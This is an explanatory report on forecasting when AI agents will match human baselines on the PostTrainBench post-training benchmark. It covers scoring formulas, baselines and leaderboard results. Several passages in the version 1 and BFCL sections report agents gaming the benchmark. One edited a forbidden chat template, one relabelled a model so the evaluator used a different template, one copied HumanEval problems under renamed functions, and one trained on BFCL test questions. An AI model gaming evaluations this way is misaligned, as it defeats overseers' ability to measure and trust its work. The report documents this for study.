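# Forecasting when AI agents will match human baselines on post-training benchmarks, and how such forecasts are resolved

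## What post-training benchmarks ask an agent to do

A post-training benchmark tests whether an AI agent can turn a raw language model into a more capable one without human help. The agent receives a model, a target exam, a limited amount of computing time and a deadline. The organisers then score the agent's finished model on the exam and compare the result with the scores of models that human teams made from the same starting point. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), the main benchmark of this kind, measured how well commercial coding agents do this in ten hours on one graphics processor. Forecasters use it to estimate a crossing date, the first date when an AI system's score equals or exceeds the human baseline, which is a score that people, or models that people built, have already achieved.

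### Base models and post-training

A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far, and writes whole passages by repeating that step. Developers first train it on text from the web, books and code, often 5 to 50 trillion tokens, according to *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026). This produces a base model, which can continue text but has not yet learned to follow instructions.

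Post-training is the further training, on examples, preferences or rewards, that turns a base model into a useful assistant. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows its effect by comparing how two models continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model, Llama 3.1 405B, continues with George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model of the same size, gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops. An official instruct model is a post-trained version released by the company that made the base model.

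Lambert divides post-training into three methods. Supervised fine-tuning uses requests paired with good answers, such as a request for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and a poem that fulfills it. Training raises the probability the model assigns to each token of the good answer. This mostly teaches the model the form of a reply, and it is the cheapest of the three methods.

Preference training starts with people comparing answers. For example, a person might read two explanations of the moon landing for a six-year-old, one written like an encyclopedia entry and one about people who built a special rocket, and pick the better one. A separate model, called the reward model, learns from many such choices to give each answer a score r. It treats the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B as σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and training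 adjusts the scores to fit people's choices. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from its starting point.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs no reward model, because a program can check the answer. In mathematics, the checker compares the final number with the correct one, and in coding it runs the model's code against a set of tests.

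These methods can raise scores substantially with the same base model. Lambert's example is OLMoE, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI, whose average on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 between two versions that differed mainly in post-training. He attributes such gains to elicitation, meaning that the base model already has much of the ability and post-training brings it out. He thinks this explanation fits light post-training, which includes ten hours on one processor, better than the heavy reinforcement learning behind the leading models.

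### Agents and harnesses

An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line or web search, to work over many steps without human help. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes agents by their ability to call tools, change the state of the system they work in, and adapt to intermediate results. For example, a chatbot can suggest a correction to a broken program, whereas an agent opens the file, changes it, runs the program, reads the error message and tries again.

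The harness is the software that runs this loop. It sends the model the record of the session so far, executes any tool calls in the reply, adds the results to the record and repeats the process. It also manages permissions and condenses the record when a session grows long. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI are the harnesses that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make for their own models, while OpenCode is open source and accepts models from many companies. Rank and colleagues call the harness a "scaffold", and Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) grew out of confusion over the two words. The distinction between model and harness matters for forecasting because a score depends on both. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max, for example, scored 19.7% on PostTrainBench in Codex CLI and 7.7% in OpenCode.

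### The task, the budget and the rules

PostTrainBench as first published uses seven tests as targets and four small base models: Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B from Alibaba, SmolLM3-3B from Hugging Face, and Gemma-3-4B from Google. The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters.

| Test | What the trained model has to do | How the score arises |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Solve competition mathematics problems | Exact match with the answer |
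| GSM8K | Solve grade-school word problems | Exact match with the answer |
| GPQA (main set) | Answer graduate-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology | Exact match with the answer |
| HumanEval | Complete Python functions from a description | Share of problems solved at the first attempt |
| BFCL v3 (one part) | Turn a request into a correct function call with exact values | Exact match with the call |
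| ArenaHard-Writing | Write creatively | GPT-5-mini compares the text with that of Qwen3-1.7B |
| HealthBench-Easy | Give health advice in conversations of five turns or more (245 questions) | GPT-5-mini grades against a rubric |

Each run pairs one base model with one test, and there are 28 pairings in total. The agent's task is to train the model to do as well as possible on the test and to leave the result in a particular folder. It gets one Nvidia H100, a processor common in AI data centres, for at most ten hours, along with unrestricted web access and the usual software packages. It gets no starter code, training data or suggested settings, and nobody answers questions. It also gets two small programs, one that reports the time left and one that runs the target test on whatever model the agent gives it.

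The wording around each test question stays fixed, so that gains come from training and not from better prompts. Base models score poorly under this rule because they often fail to put their answers in the required format. Qwen3-1.7B, for example, gets 8.5% on GPQA before training, while random guessing would give 25%.

The agent may not train on the test's questions or answers, alter the evaluation program, or fine-tune any model except the base model it received. The last rule also prevents it from downloading the official instruct model and submitting that. Some tests use an OpenAI model as grader, so the agent has a key to OpenAI's paid service, which it may use only for grading, according to a note in the evaluation program. The agent may read the test questions, download other models to try them out, and run the evaluation as often as time allows, so it can choose between its own attempts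 by their scores on the target test.

An AI judge enforces the ban on test data and on other models. The judge, GPT-5.1 Codex running as an agent in the Codex CLI harness, reads the code that each run left behind. It gives one verdict on contamination, meaning test questions or close copies of them in the training data, and another on forbidden models. It is instructed to treat unclear cases of overlap with the test as disallowed. Rank and colleagues give a flagged run the score of the untrained base model, so the run stays in the average and lowers it. They warn that the judge may miss violations or flag runs that followed the rules, so an agent's published score depends partly on the judge's accuracy.

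The final score is a weighted average over the seven tests. The official instruct models score 51.1%. Rank and colleagues ran the leading agents three times on every pairing when those agents used their makers' own harnesses, and ran the other combinations once. They estimate that renting the processor costs up to about $30 per pairing, or $840 for all 28, excluding charges for the agent's own model. Testing a new agent soon after its release is cheap by the standards of AI research, so forecasters can hope for regular new results.

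### One run from start to finish

The paper includes a condensed log of one run, in which Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model released in November 2025, worked in Claude Code to train Gemma-3-4B for HumanEval. The agent began by writing a list of seven tasks, checking the clock and confirming that it had an H100. It then tested Gemma on 20 problems before training it, and Gemma solved none.

Next the agent searched the web for a public collection of coding exercises and wrote a training program for supervised fine-tuning. The program used LoRA, which saves memory and time by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original weights unchanged. The agent also wrote a filter listing more than 70 function names from HumanEval and removed any exercise that contained one, in line with the ban on test data.

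The first training job was far too large for the run's ten-hour limit. It was set to go through 203,178 examples twice, which would have taken an estimated total of almost fifteen hours. The job was 38% complete after 5 hours 43 minutes, and the command then timed out, with more than half the budget used.

With 3 hours 57 minutes left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, doubled the number it processed at a time and trained on them once. This job finished, but the evaluation crashed. Gemma 3 handles images as well as text, and the testing software expected an image-processing configuration file that was missing. The agent fetched the file from the original model's page and reran the test, and the model solved 28.7% of 150 problems. With 48 minutes left, the agent started one more round of training, with two passes through 30,000 examples. The resulting model scored 37.3%, and the agent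 copied it into the submission folder. The whole run took 104 turns and 9 hours 20 minutes, and cost $4.62 in Opus 4.5 charges.

For comparison, the official instruct models average 71.5% on HumanEval. The agent lost time mainly through poor planning, not an inability to write code. An engineer who had estimated the job's length from its first few minutes would have stopped it. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that autonomous post-training requires more than coding: the agent has to plan its iterations, build data that suits the test, keep training jobs stable, evaluate intermediate versions and track its experiments for many hours. The system described in the paper gives the agent more structure for these tasks.

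The run's method was typical. Rank and colleagues found that every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning. Only agents with Claude models tried reinforcement learning, always after a round of supervised fine-tuning. *Agent^2 RL-Bench*, a separate benchmark that tests agents specifically on post-training with reinforcement learning, found a similar pattern under fixed budgets. Reinforcement learning on fresh attempts by the model gave the best final result on only one of its tasks, ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, where one agent raised the score from 5.97 to 93.28.

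### Why forecasters watch it

Much of AI research is hard to score because there is no agreed measure of a good research question, and it can take months to find out whether a new idea works. Rank and colleagues argue that post-training is easier to measure because standard tests show directly whether a model improved. It also matters because advances in post-training have brought large gains in reasoning, tool use and safety. Earlier benchmarks of AI research tested agents on narrower tasks or on reproducing published papers. An agent that does the whole job, from an empty folder to a finished model, is more direct evidence that AI systems can take over part of the work of building AI systems, and the trend in scores gives some idea of how fast this could happen.

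The plain-language summary of *PostTrainBench* for the International Conference on Machine Learning describes the benchmark as an early signal for researchers, companies and policymakers. Others have read it the same way. In *ImportAI 449*, an issue of his newsletter, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark asked whether agents can do the technical work and answered "yes, but not as well as humans". Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, charts the results from the benchmark's public leaderboard.

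Epoch AI describes the combined score as a reflection of broad post-training competence. That description fits the agent, which has to handle 28 pairings of base model and test, but each of the 28 resulting models is a specialist. A company's official instruct model has to chat, reason, write code, work in many languages and behave safely, whereas an agent on PostTrainBench can train each model for a single test at the expense of its other abilities. One agent's version of Gemma-3-4B beat Google's own at function calling, by 89% to 67%, but Google's model was built for general use. Rank and colleagues stress that such wins do not imply that agents can replicate the full process behind a versatile assistant.

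The budget distorts the comparison in the opposite direction. Lambert writes that building a language model often takes tens to hundreds of people and millions of dollars. He reports that the reinforcement learning for one open model, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1, ran for about 28 days on 224 processors, or roughly 150,000 processor-hours, compared with ten for an agent's run. An agent therefore has a much easier goal than a human team but far fewer resources, and nobody has shown that these differences cancel out. A ten-hour run on one machine also leaves out much of what makes real post-training difficult, including training across many machines.

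*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) presents a large source of practice tasks on which developers can train agents to do post-training. If this kind of training becomes common, scores on post-training benchmarks may rise faster than the agents' general research skill.

### What a forecast of a crossing date consists of

A forecast of a crossing date gives the probability that the crossing happens on or before each day t, written F(t) = P(T ≤ t), where T is the unknown day of the crossing. In a made-up example, a forecaster puts 10% on a crossing within six months, 50% within fifteen months and 85% within three years, which implies a 40% probability of a crossing between month six and month fifteen. The date quoted in headlines is usually the median, where F(t) reaches 50%. Two people with the same median can still disagree sharply about the next six months.

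The invented forecast leaves a 15% chance that agents match the human baseline later or never. They may never do so, even if they keep improving, because the original benchmark could end first. Rank and colleagues plan to replace tests that have become too easy, add newer base models and release harder versions.

A forecast also needs resolution criteria, the written rules for settling the question. These must specify the benchmark version, the baseline, the acceptable source of a score, and whether a single run is enough. Suppose an AI company announces that its newest agent scored 52% in the company's own harness, on a single run that no judge had checked. That score might count as crossing the baseline under one question's criteria, but not under another's until the benchmark's team had repeated the test. The same agent could then have two crossing dates months apart.

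## The human baseline and how scores are set against it

PostTrainBench's human baseline is 51.1%, the score of the official instruct versions of its four base models. Rank and colleagues ran these models on the same seven tests they used for the agents' models. Nobody gave a human engineer one H100 and ten hours, so there is no human score for the agents' task.

Import AI presented the 51.1%, which is the score of the official instruct models, as the work of human teams who post-train the same base models. But Rank and colleagues warn on the benchmark's website that the official models are not directly comparable with agents, because training them usually took more than ten hours and more than one processor. In March 2026 they relabelled the leaderboard entry from "Instruction Tuned" to "Official Instruct Models".

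### Two scores for the untrained models

The scale starts at 7.5%, the combined score of the four base models before any post-training. Base models lose many points because of how they format their answers, so Rank and colleagues tested them again with a few worked examples before each question and without the chat template, the fixed markup that separates a user's message from the model's reply. The score rose to 18.1% without any change to the models.

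The gain differs greatly between tests. On HumanEval the base models went from 12.8% to 31.5%, while on BFCL, the function-calling test, they went from 1.5% to 1.7%. GSM8K's standard version already includes ten worked examples, so the base models' rise there, from 20.4% to 45.0%, probably comes from dropping the template.

Forecasters can use 18.1% as a second threshold. If an agent scores below it, up to ten hours of training improved the model less than a better prompt would have.

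### From seven tests to one number

To compute the combined score, Rank and colleagues first average an agent's results on each test over the four base models. They then take a weighted average of the seven tests, giving more weight to tests on which the official models gained less.

To see what the weights do, take a single test and write b for the base models' average score, h for the official models' and a for the score of the models an agent trained. The gap on that test is h − b. The agent's share of the gap closed is

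g = (a − b) / (h − b)

This is 0 if the training achieved nothing and 1 if the agent's models equal the official ones.

The weight of each test is w = 1 / (h − b), divided by the sum of all seven such values, W, so that the weights add up to 1. The agent's combined score therefore exceeds that of the base models by the sum of the seven products w × (a − b), divided by W. Each product equals (a − b) / (h − b), which is g, so the agent's overall improvement is the sum of its seven shares divided by W. Every share of the official models is 1, which makes their overall improvement 7 / W. Dividing the agent's improvement by theirs removes W:

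overall share of the gap closed = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g₇) / 7

The official models lead the base models by 43.6 points on the combined score. The share of this gap that an agent closes is the average of the shares it closes on the seven tests, so closing the whole gap on any one test adds a seventh of the 43.6 points, or about 6.2. One percentage point on AIME raises the combined score three times as much as one point on BFCL, but the gap on AIME is a third as wide, so the two tests count equally.

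The results of Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent in the first version of the paper, show the calculation at work.

| Test | Base models | Base models with examples | Official instruct models | Weight | Opus 4.6 | Share closed by Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 1.7 | 5.1 | 29.2 | 22.7% | 5.0 | 0.12 |
| ArenaHard-Writing | 1.3 | 7.2 | 70.2 | 9.0% | 7.8 | 0.09 |
| BFCL | 1.5 | 1.7 | 85.0 | 7.5% | 75.9 | 0.89 |
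| GPQA | 8.5 | 22.6 | 36.2 | 22.5% | 25.5 | 0.61 |
| GSM8K | 20.4 | 45.0 | 87.0 | 9.4% | 41.0 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench-Easy | 9.5 | 19.1 | 43.3 | 18.4% | 18.8 | 0.28 |
| HumanEval | 12.8 | 31.5 | 71.5 | 10.6% | 24.7 | 0.20 |
| Combined | 7.5 | 18.1 | 51.1 | 100% | 23.2 | 0.36 |

The seven shares average 0.36, and the combined scores give the same result: (23.2 − 7.5) / (51.1 − 7.5) = 0.36. Function calling alone accounts for more than a third of this progress and for all of Opus 4.6's lead over the base models with examples. On the other six tests, Opus 4.6's average share was 0.27, while the base models with examples reached 0.28 without any training.

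The plain average holds only for results averaged over all four base models, because the weights come from those averages. Studies that save money by training a single base model also need a different baseline. *RSI-Prime* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned the open model GLM-5.3 on 350 records of earlier training experiments, all from runs in which the agent had closed more than half of the gap. The fine-tuned agent then post-trained Qwen3-4B for the six tests in a later version of the benchmark, which leaves out function calling. The resulting model scored 48.24, compared with 61.23 for the official Qwen3-4B and 15.49 for the base model. Although 48.24 is close to the four-model baseline of 51.1%, the agent had closed only 72% of the gap for Qwen3-4B by combined score, or 78% by the plain average of the shares closed on each test.

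### What the combined score can hide

An agent can make up for a shortfall on one test by beating the official models on another. *TrainExplorer* (2026), which presents a harness for automated post-training, lists the published results of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex CLI. Sol's models scored 94.38% on function calling, compared with 85.00% for the official models, and 7.50% on AIME, compared with 29.17%. Sol's shares on the two tests are 1.11 and 0.21, and its overall share is 0.66.

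The surplus adds little in this case. If no test could count for more than 1, Sol's overall share would still be 0.64. Function calling can't contribute much more, because a perfect score would give a share of only 1.18. Shares can go much higher on AIME and GPQA, because the official models score low on both. An agent whose models averaged 56.7% on AIME would have a share of 2 there. It could then make no progress on creative writing, match the official models on the other five tests, and still reach 51.1%.

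A stricter rule would require the agent to match the official models on every test. Sol matched them on one of the seven. The crossing cannot come earlier under this rule than under the combined score.

The scores also depend on which tests are included. Leaving out function calling lowers the official models' score in the original results from 51.1% to about 48.4%. It also lowers Sol's share from 0.66 to 0.58 and Opus 4.6's from 0.36 to 0.27, although neither agent's models have become any worse.

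Another weakness of the scale is that it gives credit for guessing on GPQA. Random answers in the right format score 25%, which closes (25 − 8.5) / (36.2 − 8.5), or about 60%, of the gap on this test and adds 3.7 points to the combined score. Opus 4.6's models averaged 25.5% on GPQA, barely above chance, but the agent earned a share of 0.61. On a scale that started at 25%, its share would have been 0.04.

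Guessing does not raise scores in the same way on the other tests, but a model can still gain points on them by learning the expected answer format. Rank and colleagues expect this to take agents from 7.5% to around 30% fairly easily, which is about half of the gap to the human baseline. They think the rest will probably take reinforcement learning, distillation (training on the outputs of a stronger model) or new methods. An agent with an overall share of 0.5 has therefore probably done less than half of the work.

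The baseline itself also depends partly on chance. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so the official models' 29.17% corresponds to 35 correct answers out of 120 across the four models. One more correct answer would raise the combined score by about 0.2 points. Rank and colleagues report the 51.1% baseline without an error margin, and an agent that scores within a few tenths of a point of it has not clearly passed or missed it.

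### Is the baseline too hard or too easy?

The human baseline is arguably too hard, because the official teams use thousands of processor-hours, as Rank and colleagues point out, and refine their training over many rounds. Under an agent's limits, a strong human engineer would probably also finish well below 51.1%.

It is less clear how much the time limit lowers the agents' scores. Rank and colleagues varied the time allowed and found that Claude Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving up to the tenth. They abandoned twenty-hour runs because the agents often stopped before ten hours had passed. For those agents, poor use of time was as much of a problem as the limit itself. The limit does seem to hold back better-organised agents. In one comparison on AIME, *TrainExplorer* reports that its agent's score rose from 13.33% after five hours to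 33.33% after ten, while Claude Code with the same underlying model gained nothing in the last five hours.

The argument that the baseline is too easy is that agents can specialise a model in one skill, which explains why they beat Google's general-purpose Gemma at function calling so early. Specialisation also helped against SmolLM3, which Hugging Face had itself trained for tool use. An agent's version scored 91% on BFCL, against 84% for Hugging Face's. An agent's version of Gemma-3-4B also beat Google's on GPQA, by 33% to 31%, but both scores are so close to chance that the win means little.

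Agents also gain an advantage as time passes. The official models date from 2025 and will not change, while an agent that runs in late 2026 can search the web for training data and methods published since then. Part of any rise in scores may come from the growing amount of public material.

The advantages and handicaps affect some tests more than others. Specialisation helps most where the task is narrow and the right answer has a fixed form, as in function calling. It has helped much less on AIME, where Sol's models reached about a quarter of the official score. AIME has a large weight in the combined score, so current evidence suggests the baseline is closer to too hard than too easy for judging when agents match a person working under the same rules. It is too easy for judging when agents could replace a post-training team, because such a team has to deliver a general model.

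Even so, other researchers have used the official models as a human standard. *RSI-Master* (2026) lists the results of the official Qwen3-4B and the larger Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the "Human Score", and gives its agents twelve hours to approach them. *Athanor* (2026) is closer to the work of a real team, because a group of agents trains one general model for several days without a stronger model to learn from. The model is then tested on a separate set of tasks withheld from the agents. A human baseline for that kind of job would be harder to reach, so agents would match it later.

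### Experts on the same clock

The obvious remedy is to have people do the task, as RE-Bench, published in 2024 by Wijk and colleagues at the evaluation organisation METR, did for seven problems in machine-learning research. Sixty-one experts made 71 eight-hour attempts, with the same tools and starting code as the AI agents. One problem was to fine-tune GPT-2, an early language model, to answer questions. A score of 0 matches the starting code and a score of 1 matches a strong reference solution that the benchmark's makers prepared, much like the share of the gap on PostTrainBench.

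Whether agents or human experts scored higher on RE-Bench depended on the time allowed. With two hours each, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored about twice as high as the agents. People needed time to understand a problem but gained more than the agents from each additional hour. A question about when agents would match experts on RE-Bench could therefore have resolved as "already" or "not yet" in the same month, depending on the time limit.

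Those results are for 2024 agents, so they are weak evidence of who would win at eight hours now. METR has since combined the RE-Bench tasks with a larger set of software tasks to measure time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it can complete at a given success rate. Only 24% of the study's eight-hour human attempts matched or beat the reference solution, which still supports the suspicion that an engineer with ten hours on PostTrainBench would fall short of the official models.

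Agents would pass a baseline of this kind sooner, and may already have done so. To measure it, one engineer would need 280 hours, or seven full working weeks, to work through all 28 pairings of base model and test, and a fair comparison would take several engineers. RE-Bench used 568 expert hours in total, enough for about two such passes.

### Medals and standing records

MLE-bench consists of 75 past contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model for a given dataset. Its baseline is the original human entries. An agent earns a medal if its entry would have placed high enough among them, and in a large contest a bronze medal means roughly the top tenth. The human entrants often had weeks or months, so the time limits again differ, but the baseline comes from many people who did the same task and wanted to win.

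Rank and colleagues report that by 2025, agents with advanced harnesses had reached medal level in up to 47% of the contests, or about 35 of the 75. Whether this counts as matching humans depends on the threshold. Three more contests would have given the agents medals in half the set, which is more than most human entrants could manage, but they were still far from a medal in every contest. A threshold of half the contests gives an early crossing date, and each additional contest required makes the date later.

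The hardest baseline is a record that people are still improving. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model, about the size of GPT-2, to a fixed accuracy in the shortest time on a fixed set of processors. Each new record builds on the published code of the previous one. The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives an agent the code of one record, and the agent must reproduce the speedup of the next, which is easier than setting a new record. Rank and colleagues report that the best agents recovered only 46% of the human speedup, even with hints about what the human record-holder had changed.

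Using a record of this kind as the baseline delays the date when agents pass it, because they have to beat the best result anyone has found so far, and that result keeps improving as the agents do. Agents can also fall behind again after passing the baseline, for example if an agent takes the record in March and a person takes it back in May. Once record-holders use AI systems to write and test their code, as programmers now commonly do, the record is no longer clearly a human one.

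PostTrainBench could use a similar baseline, the best AIME score anyone has achieved by training Qwen3-4B's base model for that test alone. This would remove the agents' advantage from specialisation, while people would still have unlimited computing time. Agents would reach this baseline later than the official models' score, and much later than the score of an engineer with one processor and ten hours.

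## What the benchmark's own runs show

The best score on PostTrainBench rose from 9.9% for a model released in September 2025 to 43.8% for one released a year later. The benchmark's own team measured both scores, but on different versions of the benchmark. In version 1.1 (28 July 2026), the team audited agents' runs more strictly. In version 1.2 (30 September), it dropped the function-calling test BFCL, corrected the scoring of HumanEval, repeated runs with several random seeds and used three AI judges.

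| Model | Released | Version 1 | Version 1.1 | Version 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 9.9% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 17.1% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 23.2% | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 21.6% | 22.0% | – |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 20.2% | 19.0% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | – | 28.6% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | – | 27.2% | – |
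| Claude Opus 4.8 | Mid-2026 | 34.1% | 32.9% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Mid-2026 | – | 36.2% | 31.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | – | 35.0% | 35.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | – | – | 41.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | – | – | 43.8% |
| Official instruct models | 2025 | 51.1% | 51.1% | about 48.4% (estimate) |

Rank and colleagues published the older version 1 scores in March 2026. Most of the version 1.1 scores appear in *TrainExplorer*, which reprints the benchmark's released results. The version 1 score for Opus 4.8, both scores for Opus 5 and the rest of the version 1.2 column are less certain than the others because they come from an aggregator, a website that republishes leaderboards. Its latest copy dates from 13 November 2026. One of the aggregator's figures, 36.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol in version 1.1, matches the 36.23% in *TrainExplorer*. Epoch AI's chart uses the same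 leaderboard, so it is not an independent check.

### Version 1

Rank and colleagues report that version 1 of the benchmark had seven tests, up from five in an earlier form. Their March results cover 22 combinations of model and harness. Only five scored above 18.1%, the score untrained models get when given worked examples. Three scored no higher than the untrained models do under the standard rules. One of these three was Alibaba's Qwen3 Max. Many of its runs stopped after half an hour to three hours without producing a valid model.

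The top score climbed quickly after that. Opus 4.7 took first place on 24 April, according to the benchmark's website, and the conference version of the paper gives 27.9% for the best agent. Individual companies progressed less steadily. Five OpenAI models, from GPT-5.1 Codex Max to GPT-5.4, all scored between 17.2% and 21.4% in their best published settings, and the newest did not score highest. OpenAI's large gains came with its next two models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

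Some scores changed even within version 1. In March, Rank and colleagues repeated runs for five models because agents had edited the chat template, which the rules forbid. The paper's notes on individual runs describe a related trick by Gemini 3 Pro, which had trained SmolLM3 with a different template from the one the evaluation program would use. It relabelled the finished model as a Qwen2 model so that the program would use another template, and disclosed this in its final message.

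Breaches of the ban on test data affected the scores more. The judge flagged contamination 23 times across five of the agents added late in version 1. Twelve of these flags were for Opus 4.6, which made 84 runs, and eight of the twelve were on HumanEval. In one case the agent had copied HumanEval problems into its training data and added "_custom" to the function names. Opus 4.6 made only twelve runs on HumanEval, so up to two thirds of them may have been given the untrained model's score. This probably explains why it averaged 24.7% on the test while Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model from the same company, averaged 42.4%.

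An agent can therefore gain several points by following the rules more reliably, without getting better at training models. It can also lose points when the judges get better at detecting violations.

### Stricter audits in version 1.1

Stricter audits can lower an agent's score even if nobody repeats a run, because each newly flagged run receives the untrained model's score. Opus 4.8's score fell from 34.1% to 32.9% between versions 1 and 1.1.

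GPT-5.4's results by test suggest how this happens. Four of its seven scores are the same, apart from rounding, in the March paper and in the results *TrainExplorer* reprints. The other three fell: function calling from 31.1% to 23.6%, health advice from 17.3% to 13.9%, and creative writing from 10.1% to 9.6%. If the team had repeated all the runs, every score would probably have moved a little. The pattern is consistent with judges reviewing the old runs again and flagging a few more.

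Gemini 3.1 Pro's combined score rose by 0.4 points, which stricter audits can't explain. It gained 0.8 points on function calling and 1.8 on health advice, while its other five scores stayed the same. A new audit couldn't have raised its score by clearing flagged runs, because it was the only newly audited agent with no violations in March. The team must also have changed something else about the scoring, though the effect on the combined score was small.

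### Version 1.2 and the loss of function calling

The change to version 1.2 moved scores much further. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 36.2% to 31.0%, while Opus 5's rose from 35.0% to 35.7%. Sol went from 1.2 points ahead of Opus 5 to 4.7 points behind, although neither model had changed.

Dropping BFCL explains most of Sol's fall. Removing a test lowers an agent's weighted average if the agent scored above its average on that test, and raises it if the agent scored below. Sol's models averaged 94.4% on BFCL, by far their best result. BFCL's weight was 7.46%, so taking it out of Sol's version 1.1 results and rescaling the other weights gives

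(36.2 − 0.0746 × 94.4) / (1 − 0.0746) = 31.5%

This is half a point above Sol's published score in version 1.2. Together, the corrected HumanEval scoring, the additional seeds and the new judges therefore made little difference to Sol's score, though their individual effects may have been larger and cancelled out.

For Opus 5, the average BFCL score can only be estimated from its rise of 0.7 points. Dropping BFCL would produce that rise if its models had averaged about 26% on the test. This is a rough guess because the other changes may also have contributed.

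The same adjustment would change the ranking of other agents. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 32.0% in version 1.1, behind Opus 4.8 at 32.9%. Without BFCL, Kimi K3 would score 33.8%, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 31.8% and Sol at 31.5%.

Comparing scores from different versions can therefore mislead. Opus 5.5's 43.8% in the autumn is 7.6 points higher than Sol's 36.2% in July, but within version 1.2 Opus 5.5 leads Sol by 12.8 points.

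Two problems gave good reason to distrust BFCL. The section of the public dataset labelled "train" contains the test questions, and Rank and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 Codex Max had often trained on it. Across twelve ten-hour runs on BFCL, it did so with three of the four base models. The test also left little room for improvement once an agent's models averaged over 94%.

### The human baseline in version 1.2

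The 51.1% baseline includes BFCL, so it does not apply to version 1.2. Without BFCL, the baseline is the 48.4% calculated earlier, and the untrained models score 8.0% instead of 7.5%.

This is still an estimate because it assumes that the official models' scores on the other six tests have not changed. The corrected HumanEval scoring has probably changed at least one of those scores. It may also have changed the weights, which depend on the gap between official and untrained models on each test.

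The error from HumanEval alone is probably modest. If the correction raised the official models' HumanEval score by ten points and didn't change the untrained models' score, the baseline would be about 49.0%. If both scores rose ten points, it would be about 49.6%. New runs of the official models on all six tests could change the baseline more, in either direction.

The choice of baseline now matters a good deal. Opus 5.5 is 4.6 points below the estimated baseline of 48.4% but 7.3 points below the old baseline of 51.1%. On the estimated scale, Opus 5.5 has closed about 89% of the gap between the untrained and the official models, and GPT-6 Astra has closed about 84%. With the old baseline and the old starting point, the figure for Opus 5.5 would be 83%.

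### Results by test

The newest detailed results, for version 1.1, are in *TrainExplorer*, which lists eight agents that the benchmark's team ran but omits Opus 5. The table below compares the best score on each test in March with the best score among those eight agents.

| Test | Official models | Best in March | Best in version 1.1 | Share of gap closed in version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 29.2% | 5.0% (Opus 4.6) | 11.7% (Kimi K3) | 0.36 |
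| ArenaHard-Writing | 70.2% | 10.2% (Sonnet 4.6) | 36.7% (Kimi K3) | 0.51 |
| HealthBench-Easy | 43.3% | 18.8% (Opus 4.6) | 31.8% (Kimi K3) | 0.66 |
| GPQA | 36.2% | 28.0% (GPT-5.4) | 30.7% (GPT-5.5) | 0.80 |
| GSM8K | 87.0% | 55.9% (GPT-5.2) | 76.3% (Kimi K3) | 0.84 |
| HumanEval | 71.5% | 42.4% (Sonnet 4.6) | 64.0% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 0.87 |
| BFCL | 85.0% | 75.9% (Opus 4.6) | 94.4% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 1.11 |

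Agents were furthest behind on competition mathematics, where Kimi K3's 11.7% on AIME corresponds to 14 correct answers, compared with 35 for the official models. They were next furthest behind on creative writing, although the best score there more than tripled between March and July. The share for GPQA overstates the agents' performance because it includes credit for guessing. The best agent's models beat chance by only about half as much as the official models did.

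A hypothetical agent with the best version 1.1 score on every test would have a combined score of 39.7%, more than 11 points below the official models. Different agents failing on different tests can therefore explain only part of the remaining gap.

Most of the progress since March came from the easier tests. Sol's combined score in version 1.1 is 13 points higher than Opus 4.6's was in March. HumanEval contributed 4.2 of these points and GSM8K 2.7, while AIME contributed only 0.6 despite having the largest weight. Part of the gain on HumanEval may reflect Opus 4.6's flagged runs.

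Without BFCL, the imaginary agent would score 35.3%, 8.5 points below Opus 5.5. Even with 100% on HumanEval, it would score only 39.4%. Unless the weights have changed a lot, the models Opus 5.5 trained must have beaten the best version 1.1 score on at least one of the harder tests, which are AIME, creative writing, health advice, GPQA and GSM8K.

By March, agents had already beaten the official models in three pairings of base model and benchmark: Gemma-3-4B and SmolLM3-3B on function calling (BFCL), and Gemma-3-4B on GPQA. Gemma's 89% on function calling calls for some caution because it came from GPT-5.1 Codex Max, which often trained models on BFCL's test questions. The judge presumably cleared this run, since the run kept its score. Sol's later results are stronger evidence because its models beat the official ones on average across all four base models.

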